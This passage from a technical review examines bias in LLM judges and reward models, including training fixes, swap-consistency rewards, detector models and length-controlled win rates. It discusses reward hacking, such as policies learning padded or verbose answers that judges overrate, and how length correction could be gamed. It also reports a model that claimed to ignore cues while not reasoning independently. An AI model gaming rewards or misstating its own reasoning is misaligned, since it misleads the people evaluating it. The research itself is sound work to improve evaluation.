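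Some of the improvement could also be legitimate. An invented citation is a good reason to trust an answer less, and padding makes an answer harder to read. Gemini-2.5-Pro had also filtered out rewritten pairs when it could no longer clearly identify the better answer, which could make the altered versions easier to judge than the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two strong Skywork reward models were slightly less accurate on the altered versions, so these effects don't seem large enough to explain a gain of 6.5 points.

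The deciding test is to put the cue on the better answer. If researchers lengthen that answer without changing its content, a judge that ignores length will keep its verdict, as will one that only looks for faults. A judge that penalises length will sometimes switch to the worse answer. A judge that penalises rewritten text might also switch, so researchers would need to test a second version of the better answer, paraphrased at its original length by the model that lengthened it.

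### Making the cue uninformative

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, ran a similar test on exam questions instead of chatbot answers. They gave models a question with two options and a claim about popular opinion, such as "90% of people choose X". In their method, Epistemic Independence Training, the claim supports the right option in half of the training questions and the wrong option in the other half, so agreeing or disagreeing with the crowd does not help a model find the answer.

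For comparison, they trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on questions where the claim always supported the wrong option. The table shows the percentage of choices that stayed the same when they added the claim to a new question.

| Training | Claim supports wrong option | Claim supports right option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 90.4 |
| Claim always wrong | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Claim wrong half the time | 80.0 | 89.7 |

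Training on wrong claims alone made the model better at resisting them, but it also made right claims change the model's choice much more often. The model had partly learned to do the opposite of what the crowd recommends. This is direct evidence that one-sided data can cause over-correction under reinforcement learning. If Wang and colleagues had tested only wrong claims, as BSR would, the over-corrected model would have looked the best of the three.

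Balancing the data wasn't enough to produce the gain. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the results were indistinguishable from those of the untrained model. Their full method adds a reward that depends on the claim:

- If the claim is wrong, the model gains γ₁ for choosing the right option and loses γ₁ for following the claim.
- If the claim is right, the model gains nothing extra for the right option and loses γ₂ for the wrong one.

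These are added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a smaller-scale check that the output is properly structured. Removing the part that depends on the claim lowered the share of choices that withstood a wrong claim from 80.0% to 65.8%.

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under these rewards is to ignore the claim entirely, which is true for a model that knows the answer but not always for one that is unsure. The reward for a right choice exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 + 2γ₁ when the claim is wrong and by 1 + γ₂ when the claim is right. With both penalties set to a hypothetical 0.5, a model that always opposes the claim receives an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for guessing and 0.25 for always following the claim. An unsure model therefore does better by opposing the claim than by ignoring it, unless γ₂ is at least twice γ₁.

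The trained model is right more often when claims about popular opinion support the right option (91.9%) than when they support the wrong one (83.3%). The pattern reverses with irrelevant information, a cue absent from its training. The model is then right 77.5% of the time when the cue points to the right option and 85.0% when it points to the wrong one. This may be a mild over-correction.

A comparison with bias-aware training suggests that some of the drop in BSR may have come from learning to penalise the cue. Wang and colleagues found that a reward for correctness had little effect when the cue was balanced, while Zhou and colleagues found that it had a large effect when style cues were always on the rejected answer. However, the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

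Wang and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. In one question about clocks on a fast-moving spaceship, the untrained model correctly worked out that the clocks would appear to run slow, but then abandoned this answer because an "authoritative analysis" recommended the other one. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning wrote that it shouldn't let authority influence it, but it did not work through the physics and also picked the wrong answer.

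This was typical of the 50 samples that Wang and colleagues took from each method. The fine-tuned model used the language of independent thinking in 89% of its samples but checked its answer with actual steps in only 12%. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 72% and 91%. Reinforcement learning may not explain these differences on its own, because the two methods also used different training signals. But the results show that a judge's claim to be ignoring a cue isn't good evidence that it is doing so.

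### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

Even when every pair appears in both orders, a reward for correctness may do little to discourage position bias if the judge can't tell which answer is better. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average reward is 0.5. A judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it after the swap gets the same average, because it is right in both orders half the time and wrong in both the other half.

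*J1* (2025) adds a consistency reward that separates these two strategies. The judge earns 1 only if it gives the correct verdict in both orders. Always picking the first answer now earns nothing, while choosing an answer at random and keeping it in both orders earns 0.5 on average. The judges are Llama-based models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained with GRPO.

*MJ1* (2026) applies a similar reward to a judge that reads images as well as text. The judge scores both answers and earns the consistency reward if its preference correctly reverses when the answers swap places. Training skips examples where every original judgment is wrong, because the judge could otherwise learn from them just to produce the right format.

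Some methods reward consistency even if the verdict is wrong. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), the judge gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one in each order. It also gains λ in each order if the two verdicts agree, and loses λ if they don't. Ignoring small adjustments for length and format, a judge that is wrong in both orders averages −1 + λ, and one that is right in only one order averages −λ. If λ is greater than 0.5, the judge that is wrong in both orders scores higher.

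*J4R* (2025) changes the training procedure instead. It notes that ordinary swap augmentation presents the two orders of a response pair to the model as unrelated examples. J4R's version of GRPO treats the two orders as equivalent starting points and links them in training.

Putting both answer orders in the same group can help GRPO correct position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. Its judgments are all right when the better answer comes first and all wrong when it comes second. If each order forms its own group, every judgment in a group gets the same reward, so GRPO can't correct the bias. If the two orders share a group, the average reward is 0.5, and the judgments made with the better answer second fall below it. J4R reports that its method improves consistency and accuracy, and that judges are less consistent on harder tasks, especially reasoning.

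Like swap augmentation, these rewards don't address length or style bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so it loses reward only when the shorter one is labelled as better.

### FairJudge

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in a single judge. Their training data come from JudgeLM's collection, in which GPT-4 scored pairs of answers. They kept about 7,900 of the 100,000 records, with a larger share of difficult ones, and used them to build a training set called FairJudge-16K. Training has three stages:

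1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to follow an explicit rubric and to give its reasoning before the verdict.
2. DPO is meant to remove biases. The data vary the order, length and formatting of answers, as well as the style of reasoning and the model that wrote it, while trying to keep the meaning the same. The judge learns to prefer an unbiased judgment to a biased one.
3. GRPO is meant to make the judge consistent between scoring answers separately and comparing them directly.

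The training method is less closely tied to bias than these aims suggest. For DPO, a stronger model provides the preferred judgment, and the current judge or a weaker model provides the rejected one. The two judgments may therefore differ in accuracy as much as in bias, so the judge could improve by imitating the stronger model's general judgment.

The consistency reward in the third stage is mostly a correctness reward. For a comparison, the judge receives 2 points if its verdict matches the order of the two reference scores, and 0 if it doesn't. For a single score, it receives 2 points minus the score's distance from the reference, with a minimum of 0. If the reference is 8, a score of 7 receives 1 point. The training never compares the judge's scores with its pairwise verdicts, so consistency comes only from matching the same references in both formats. If those references reflect GPT-4's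 preference for long answers, the reward reinforces the same preference in the judge.

The table shows percentage agreement with the reference labels for the 8-billion-parameter judge and for versions that skip one stage. Humans labelled PandaLM's test set.

| Training | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1 | 76.3 | 68.6 |
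| Without DPO | 75.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| Without GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| All three stages | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

The full method does best on all three tests, and every stage seems to contribute. The 7.2-point gain on the human labels is the most persuasive result. DPO, the stage meant to reduce bias, adds just over 1 point on PandaLM and JudgeLM but 3.4 points on FairJudge's own benchmark.

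That benchmark comes from the same pipeline as the training data, although Yang and colleagues kept its examples out of training. Judges trained on similar data therefore have an advantage on it. JudgeLM-7B, which was trained on the original collection, agrees with 69.6% of its labels, compared with 56.0% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3. On RewardBench, which was built independently, JudgeLM-7B scores 46.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scores 83.3%. FairJudge scores 84.8% there, up from 82.1% for its base model, so its improvement isn't confined to data from its own pipeline.

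Agreement between the judge's separate scores and its direct comparisons also rose, from 60.6% to 65.5%, but this too was measured on FairJudge's own benchmark. The two still disagree on about a third of the examples.

According to its abstract, *FairJudge* reduces selected biases unrelated to meaning, but none of the published results measures position or length bias directly. A judge can agree with more labels because it has become less biased, because it assesses quality better, or because it has learned the labeller's preferences. Yang and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by testing the judge before and after the DPO stage with the answers swapped and their lengths changed.

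## Tests on other biases, judges and domains

Developers often say that a repair to a judge generalises. This can mean four different things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others:

- The repair works on other biases. A fair test leaves whole bias types out of training, along with their close relatives. If the training data include invented statistics, a test with invented citations is only partly new.
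- The repair works on other judges. The judges in the test should have played no part in building the data.
- The repair works on other subjects or in other languages. Researchers have to compare verdicts before and after adding the cue, because a judge that knows no law will misjudge legal answers of any length.
- The repair works on another team's data. The pairs should target the same biases, but the developer shouldn't have chosen the questions, the rewriting model or the filters. Srivastava and colleagues attempted this when they tested Crome on reWordBench, which another group designed.

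All four tests need a control judge given the same amount of ordinary training by the same method. They also need some pairs in which the better answer has the cue, to detect over-correction.

### OffsetBias on another team's test

On Park and colleagues' own benchmark, OffsetBias raised their generative judge's accuracy from 66.3% to 85.0%. Zhou and colleagues later used OffsetBias as a comparison for bias-aware training and tested the resulting judges on JudgeBiasBench. The table gives percentages, with results for ordinary training before the slash and results with OffsetBias after it.

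| Judge | BSR | Accuracy with cue | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | 20.7 / 20.5 | 64.9 / 66.9 | 80.4 / 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 33.3 / 29.6 | 56.9 / 60.9 | 89.9 / 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 31.2 / 27.7 | 60.0 / 63.5 | 89.4 / 87.3 |

The generative judge's BSR was about the same with OffsetBias as with ordinary data. The untrained Qwen model has a BSR of 26.9%. However, the two trained judges differed in training method as well as data. The ordinary judge had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, while the OffsetBias judge had only supervised fine-tuning. Measuring the effect of OffsetBias would require a third judge, trained on the ordinary data with supervised fine-tuning only.

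The reward models give a cleaner comparison because both versions use the hinge loss and differ only in their data. Adding OffsetBias reduced BSR by 3.7 points for Qwen and 3.5 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues' own planted answers reduced the Qwen model's BSR by 18.9 points with the same loss.

The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and the test suits their own data better. Their planted answers cover all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, whereas Park and colleagues targeted only two of the twelve, length and concreteness. Those two account for 653 of the 3,004 cases in the reward models' test. If the Qwen model's whole improvement came from those cases, its BSR on them would have fallen by about 17 points, a respectable result. The published figures for the retrained judges are overall averages, so they don't show whether this happened.

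It's also unclear which pairs went into the retest. Zhou and colleagues describe rejected answers that have critical errors but appealing surface qualities. That description fits Park and colleagues' erroneous method better than their off-topic method, which produced most of their gain on LLMBar. If the retest used newly written pairs of the erroneous kind, it left out an important part of the original dataset.

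That could help explain why RewardBench scores fell slightly for all three judges, whereas Park and colleagues' own reward model, made by merging two models, had gained 4 points. The base model seems less likely to explain the weak retest results, because Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama-3-8B that Park and colleagues used, improved no more than Qwen did.

The retest therefore suggests that OffsetBias gives a reward model some protection on another team's data, but much less than its original results implied. It is not yet known whether the same is true of generative judges.

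### A separate model that advises the judge

Developers can apply a repair to another judge by repeating the training. Zhou and colleagues' method, for example, worked about equally well on Qwen and Llama reward models. But customers can't freely retrain a commercial judge whose weights are secret. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, leave the judge unchanged and train a second model to advise it. (They are a different group from the FairJudge team.)

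Their reasoning-based bias detector works in a loop:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict and the judge's name. It reasons in writing about whether the verdict is biased, then answers yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the judge reads the detector's analysis and judges again.
4. The loop ends when the detector finds no bias or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

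The detector covers length, position, the bandwagon effect and emotional tone. To create its training data, Yang and colleagues altered pairs to add one of these cues and labelled a verdict as biased if it would count towards BSR. A teacher model wrote an analysis of each verdict, and they kept only the analyses that reached the correct label. They fine-tuned detectors with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the remaining 1,669 examples.

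With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the reported average gains across eight judges are 18.5 percentage points in accuracy and 10.9 in consistency. Consistency is the share of pairs that the judge gets right both before and after the alteration. GPT-4o's accuracy on the length test rose 19.6 points, from 71.6% to 91.2%.

The overall accuracy gain of 18.5 points leaves out position bias and depends heavily on length bias. Gains averaged 37.2 points on length, 9.9 on the bandwagon effect and 8.5 on emotional tone. Without length, the overall gain would be 9.2 points.

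The length test uses school maths problems. In the original pairs, both answers show their working. In the altered pairs, the right answer is only the final number, about 2 tokens long, while the wrong answer still averages 139 tokens. The table shows each judge's percentage accuracy on the original pairs, on the altered pairs, and on the altered pairs with the detector's advice. The figures for the original pairs are calculated from the published counts of verdicts.

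| Judge | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Altered, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 71.6 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 52.8 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.6 | 76.0 | 96.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.8 | 22.6 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 20.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0 | 56.2 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 95.5 | 61.9 | 93.7 |

A detector that only removed length bias would return each judge to its accuracy on the original pairs. With the detector, six of the eight judges score within 5 points of that accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scores almost 45 points above it, so most of its gain must come from something other than removing length bias.

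The detector may be solving the maths problem and in effect giving the judge the answer, which would correct an error rather than a bias. GPT-4o's accuracy on the length test rose to 76.4% when it was given only the information that its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when it was given the detector's full reasoning.

Alternatively, the detector may have learned that the shorter answer is always right, as it was in the altered maths pairs. Yang and colleagues tested this by building pairs in which the longer answer is always right. A detector they had trained only on the yes-or-no labels scored zero on these pairs, although it had done well on the original test. The detector trained on written reasoning still did well, which makes the first explanation more likely. The label-only detector had clearly over-corrected, which the original test alone would not have shown.

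There is fairly good evidence that the detector works with different judges. Its training examples for each bias came from a single judge's verdicts, such as GPT-4o's for position, so in 28 of the 32 combinations of judge and bias, it advised a judge whose verdicts on that bias it had not been trained on. Consistency rose in all 32 combinations. The detector's advice adds an average of 6.6 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per example.

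### Biases left out of training

Zhou and colleagues train and test on the same twelve bias types, so their results don't show whether bias-aware training protects a judge against other types. They could find out by retraining with each type left out in turn and testing on that type. Leaving out a whole group of related types would be stricter, because a judge trained to discount invented figures may also discount invented citations. For example, they could train only on cues in the surrounding context and test on cues in the wording of the answers.

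Yin and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of the bias detector on three biases that were missing from its training: fake citations, a confident tone and formatting. They used it to advise three newer judges without retraining it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the standard prompt. The last column shows the change in positional agreement, which concerns a bias the detector was trained on.

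| Judge | Fake citations | Confident tone | Formatting | Positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −5.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.4 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 4 | +10.8 | −1.2 | −2.6 | −23.3 |

On the three new biases, the detector lowered accuracy in five of nine cases, although average accuracy across the nine rose by 1.2 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that its learned patterns don't appear to transfer. They too were testing a rival to their own method, and their conclusion leaves out the results for citations, where all three judges improved.

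Training the detector on the bandwagon effect may have helped it with citations, since both cues offer someone else's opinion as a reason to believe an answer. But by the same logic, training it on emotional tone should have helped with a confident tone, and it didn't.

The judges' starting accuracy may matter more than the type of bias. All three judges were right on more than 90% of the pairs for tone and formatting, so the detector had few errors to correct and many sound verdicts that it could wrongly change. In Yang and colleagues' own test, half the verdicts were biased. The detector caught 78% of those and wrongly flagged about 14% of the others.

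Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on only 12 of the 500 formatting pairs. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 9 of those 12 mistakes and 70 of the 488 correct verdicts. Even if the judge kept its verdict on most of the false alarms, it could still end up less accurate.

High starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same judges improved on several of the biases the detector was trained on, where they also had little room to improve. On length, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 94.0% to 97.8% and gpt-oss-120b from 95.0% to 97.2%. The detector does seem less reliable on new biases, but only by a few points.

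The fall in positional agreement is more serious. Yang and colleagues found that the detector made all eight of their judges 4 to 11 points more consistent when the order of the responses was swapped. The two studies measure consistency differently. Yang and colleagues count only pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, while Yin and colleagues count any pair with matching verdicts.

The detector's design may also be part of the problem. It receives the answers in one order and has to predict the judge's verdict in the other. If it flags the comparison in one order but not in the other, two matching verdicts can become a mismatch. Running the comparison in both orders would make the prediction unnecessary.

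### Training on paraphrases

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tried a more general approach that doesn't require a list of biases. They trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, then tested it on 28 kinds of change to RewardBench. These include paraphrasing itself, as well as adding quotation marks, introducing typing errors, translating the text into Spanish and back, and renaming the variables in a program.

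They trained on answers that already had scores, not on preference pairs. If t is the score in the dataset, r is the model's score for the original answer and r′ is its score for the paraphrase, the loss is

loss = (r − t)² + α(r − r′)²

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises any gap between the two versions. The weight α is 10. The comparison method adds the paraphrases as extra examples, which gives the loss (r − t)² + (r′ − t)².

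Suppose the dataset's score is 3. One model scores the original answer 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, while another scores both 3.5. Under the simpler method, both models have a loss of 0.5. With the paraphrase penalty, the first has a loss of 10.25 and the second 0.25, because a disagreement between two versions of the same answer adds much more to the loss than a small error shared by both.

The table compares ordinary training (before the slash) with the paraphrase penalty (after it). The first two columns give accuracy in percent, and the last two give the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

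| Category | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Drop after paraphrasing | Drop after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 90.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 66.4 | 54.1 / 57.7 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 78.9 | 75.3 / 73.1 | 11.8 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 84.9 | 65.9 / 69.1 | 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 16.6 |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from other changes in every category. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on paraphrases generalises well to other changes, and the higher accuracy on altered pairs in three of the four categories supports this. However, the improvement is smaller than the reduced drop suggests, because the model trained with the penalty is also less accurate before the changes. This lower starting accuracy accounts for more than half of the reduction on Chat Hard and all of it on Safety,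 where the model is also less accurate after the changes.

The mechanism is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. On Chat Hard and Reasoning, training on paraphrases hardly changed the drop from paraphrasing but considerably reduced the drop from other changes. The penalty may make the model's scores less erratic in general rather than teach it that wording doesn't matter.

Most of the 28 changes affect both answers in the same way, so they test whether a judge's verdicts are stable, not whether it favours a cue. One exception swaps the formats of maths answers. In every maths pair in RewardBench, the right answer puts its result in a box and the wrong answer puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats could reduce a leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that the model had been relying on the box. But the results for the paraphrase penalty combine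 all the changes, so they don't show whether it weakens a particular cue such as the box. Length isn't among the 28 changes.

### Other subjects and formats

Wu and colleagues' reward model learned from a dataset of open-ended conversations that doesn't specifically cover programming or mathematics. Its 3.2-point gain on altered Reasoning pairs is therefore evidence of transfer to new subjects. The penalty didn't help on safety, which the dataset also doesn't specifically cover.

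Yang and colleagues trained the bias detector on length bias using only maths problems, then tested it on factual questions. The accuracy of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose from 71.2% to 79.6% with the 8-billion-parameter detector and to 88.2% with the 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller detector removed 29% of Haiku's mistakes on the factual questions, compared with 83% on the altered maths pairs. This fits the suspicion that much of its success in maths came from solving the problems itself. Some of the benefit still carried over to another subject, though the test covered only one judge and one bias.

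In a further test, the short correct answer came with a statement that 90% of people preferred the longer one. GPT-4o-mini gained 45.0 points from the detector's advice, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 63.8. The detector had been trained on each of the two biases separately, but not on the combination.

Tuned judges face a broader problem than bias when the task changes. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges from 2023 on tasks their developers had not trained them for. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of them. Each was trained on single-turn questions, while MT-Bench contains multi-turn conversations. The last column combines LLMBar's four misleading subsets, weighted by size.

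| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | MT-Bench | LLMBar, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 48.7 | 28 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 23 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 71 |

JudgeLM nearly matches GPT-4 on its own test but falls well behind it on MT-Bench. On the misleading pairs, all three tuned judges pick the better answer much less often than chance, so something about the worse answers biases the judges toward them. Huang and colleagues conclude that a tuned judge isn't a general substitute for GPT-4.

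Changing the judging format reduced accuracy more than changing the dataset did. Auto-J did better on PandaLM's test than PandaLM did. But Prometheus, which was trained to score one answer at a time, was right on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's test when it compared two answers directly. Its accuracy was 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and the higher-scoring answer was taken as its choice.

Tuned judges also did worse than GPT-4 on specialised criteria. Auto-J was right on 63.1% of a test for factual errors in dialogue, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4. On a safety benchmark, Auto-J scored 86.9% and GPT-4 scored 98.8%. Huang and colleagues say that the tuned judges did about as well with their original prompts as with prompts that named the criterion, and infer that the judges could no longer follow instructions. The scores were mostly similar, but on the safety benchmark Auto-J scored only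 71.8% with its original prompt, so it was still responding to the instructions there.

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one task turned the judges into narrow classifiers. They trained a much smaller model, DeBERTa, to predict the verdicts without writing any text. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, only about a point below JudgeLM, so writing text evidently added little on that test. DeBERTa's verdicts also agreed more closely with those of a generative judge trained on the same data than with GPT-4's.

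The comparison with GPT-4 can't measure how much ability the judges lost in tuning, because GPT-4 is also a far stronger model. Measuring that loss would require testing the base models before tuning. The judges are also old, and none were trained on counterexamples. Tuning doesn't always leave a judge below chance on the misleading pairs, since Park and colleagues' Llama-3-8B judge later did better even with ordinary training data. Five people worked on both this study and JudgeBiasBench, so the two critical assessments of tuned judges aren't fully independent.

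Newer tuned judges can still perform poorly when the format changes. Yang and colleagues tested Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge, based on Llama 3.1, on science questions with three or four options and an emotional tone. It was right on 61.4%, compared with 86.1% for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B. The Skywork judge was more consistent than the general-purpose model in the position bias test, which used ordinary comparisons of two answers.

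Losing flexibility also limits how a developer can address bias later. When Huang and colleagues prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their usual output format. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. A judge this rigid might also ignore a warning about bias or a detector's advice.

Huang and colleagues suggest using a tuned judge only where it is confident. Their method measures how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible next tokens, then adjusts for how uncertain its base model was. It sends the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4, which raised JudgeLM's accuracy on the safety benchmark from 82.8% to 96.4%. But confidence may be a poor guide to bias, since a judge that always prefers long answers could be sure of its preference.

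These experiments don't settle how well a debiased judge would work in medicine, law or languages other than English. Testing that would require people with the relevant expertise to confirm that adding a cue hadn't changed which answer was better. Padding a legal answer, for example, might introduce an exception that matters.

### Newer judges

A published set of counterexamples stays fixed as judges change. Park and colleagues kept only the pairs that misled GPT-3.5 or a judge based on Llama-3-8B, and in these pairs the worse answer is usually the longer one. A newer judge may already judge them correctly, or may already favour short answers slightly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Soumik's tests.

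Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the pairs. If they are part of a large training set for a new reward model, the final weight on length depends mostly on the whole mixture. Brief fine-tuning of an existing judge is riskier because the judge already has its own length preference. If fine-tuning lowers the weight on length by 0.85, a judge that started at +0.85 ends at zero, as intended, but one that started at −0.20 ends at −1.05 and gives the longer of two equally good answers only a 26% chance of winning. The actual change would probably be smaller for a judge that already ranks the pairs correctly, since its loss on them is low.

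Bharadwaj and colleagues saw something similar with flattery, where counterexamples further lowered a preference that was already weaker than people's.

A judge can score high on an old length test without preferring short answers. On the altered maths pairs, Yang and colleagues' eight judges scored between 20% and 76% with no advice, while Yin and colleagues' three newer judges scored between 76% and 95% on the same dataset. The newer judges may be less biased or just better at arithmetic, since a judge that can solve the problem doesn't need to consider length. Pairs of answers with equal content but different lengths would show whether a new judge prefers long or short answers.

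The bias detector can also become outdated, partly because it uses the judge's name. In one published example, it infers that GPT-4o-mini probably followed the majority, partly because smaller models may be less able to analyse the answers. Its training data would contain no such information about a judge released later.

Developers who want to reuse old counterexamples could first run the new judge on them and keep only the pairs it gets wrong. They could then do the same with pairs in which the longer answer is better. If the judge makes more mistakes on the second set, it needs counterexamples that favour longer answers.

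## Evidence from trained policies and deployed systems

The tests discussed so far measure a judge on a fixed set of answers. When the judge's scores are used as the reward for training a model, the model learns to produce more of whatever kind of answer the judge overrates. A bias that affects too few answers to show up in a test can therefore come to affect most of the trained model's answers.

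Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's answers contains a kind of padding that the judge scores above every good answer. A test on ordinary answers would include so few of these that the judge could look almost unbiased. The developer then uses best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers to each prompt and the judge picks the one it scores highest. With 8 answers per prompt, the chance that at least one has the padding, and so is picked, is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. With 64 answers it is 47%, and with 500 it is over 99%.

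Training can go further because it changes the policy, the model that writes the answers. Once padded answers start to win, the policy writes more of them, and their share rises above 1 in 100.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people so that they could check quality as often as they liked. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on preference pairs labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

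For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score follows this curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the policy's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at d = 2 and return to zero at d = 4. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress. Because α and β change smoothly with the proxy's size, Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a given size.

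*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It increases the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and reports that a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of that number fits the results well. This square root grows by only 40% over that range, so the benefit of extra data seems to grow slowly.

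Neither study can detect a bias in the gold model itself, such as a preference for long answers.

An average score on a bias test can also hide the weakness that optimisation exploits. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and finds severe failures on particular subcategories across eight reward models. Optimisation favours whichever pattern raises the reward most. The paper's remedy edits the layer that turns the model's internal state into a score, removing the part that responds to the hacking patterns. This needs no retraining, but someone still has to supply examples of the patterns.

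Developers can also limit the damage by keeping the policy close to its starting point. In *ODIN*'s experiments, a stronger penalty for moving away limited the growth in answer length, but the policy also won fewer comparisons. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* summarises earlier work which found that combining several reward models slows reward hacking but does not prevent it. The paper also reports that its own adversarial training produced better policies.

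### Correcting win rates for length

Comparing two policies requires another judge, which in most of this research is a version of GPT-4. In AlpacaEval, the policy answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. The policy's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Because the judge tends to rate long answers higher, a reward model that encourages verbosity can look better than one that doesn't.

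Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this after the judging is done. They fit a model in which the log-odds of a win are

θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ

θ is the policy's strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, and Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation s. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the last. φ is the effect of length, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this policy. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. If the length term contributed +0.6 on some instruction and everything else −0.4, the judge would prefer the policy's answer with a probability of 55%. Without the length term, the figure is 40%.

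Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could change the scores by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction removed less of the gap for Claude 2.1, whose rates changed from 9.2% and 24.4% to 18.2% and 30.3%. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

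The correction also reordered the leaderboard. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The biggest falls were among open models trained with human feedback, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

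A developer could game this kind of correction by cutting answers short wherever the policy does badly, so that the regression attributes the bad results to length and discounts them. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps φ from absorbing a model's real failures.

### Policies trained with debiased reward models

The table compares policies that used an ordinary reward model (before the slash) with policies that used a debiased one (after it). Length is the average number of characters per answer, and win rates are percentages. Liu and colleagues tested RRM, which adds answers from other prompts, and their own version of ODIN, which scores length separately. Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM, which fits a curve to the length bias.

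| Reward model | Policy | Method | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B | Best of 8 | 3,072 / 1,770 | 50.1 / 53.2 | 36.9 / 47.7 |
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B | Best of 64 | 2,992 / 1,770 | 57.6 / 63.0 | 40.5 / 62.8 |
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 2,416 / 1,723 | 41.1 / 43.3 | 33.5 / 52.5 |
| ODIN | Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 2,416 / 1,559 | 41.1 / 37.1 | 33.5 / 48.3 |
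| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B | Best of 8 | 638 / 543 | 73.8 / 76.4 | 68.3 / 72.6 |
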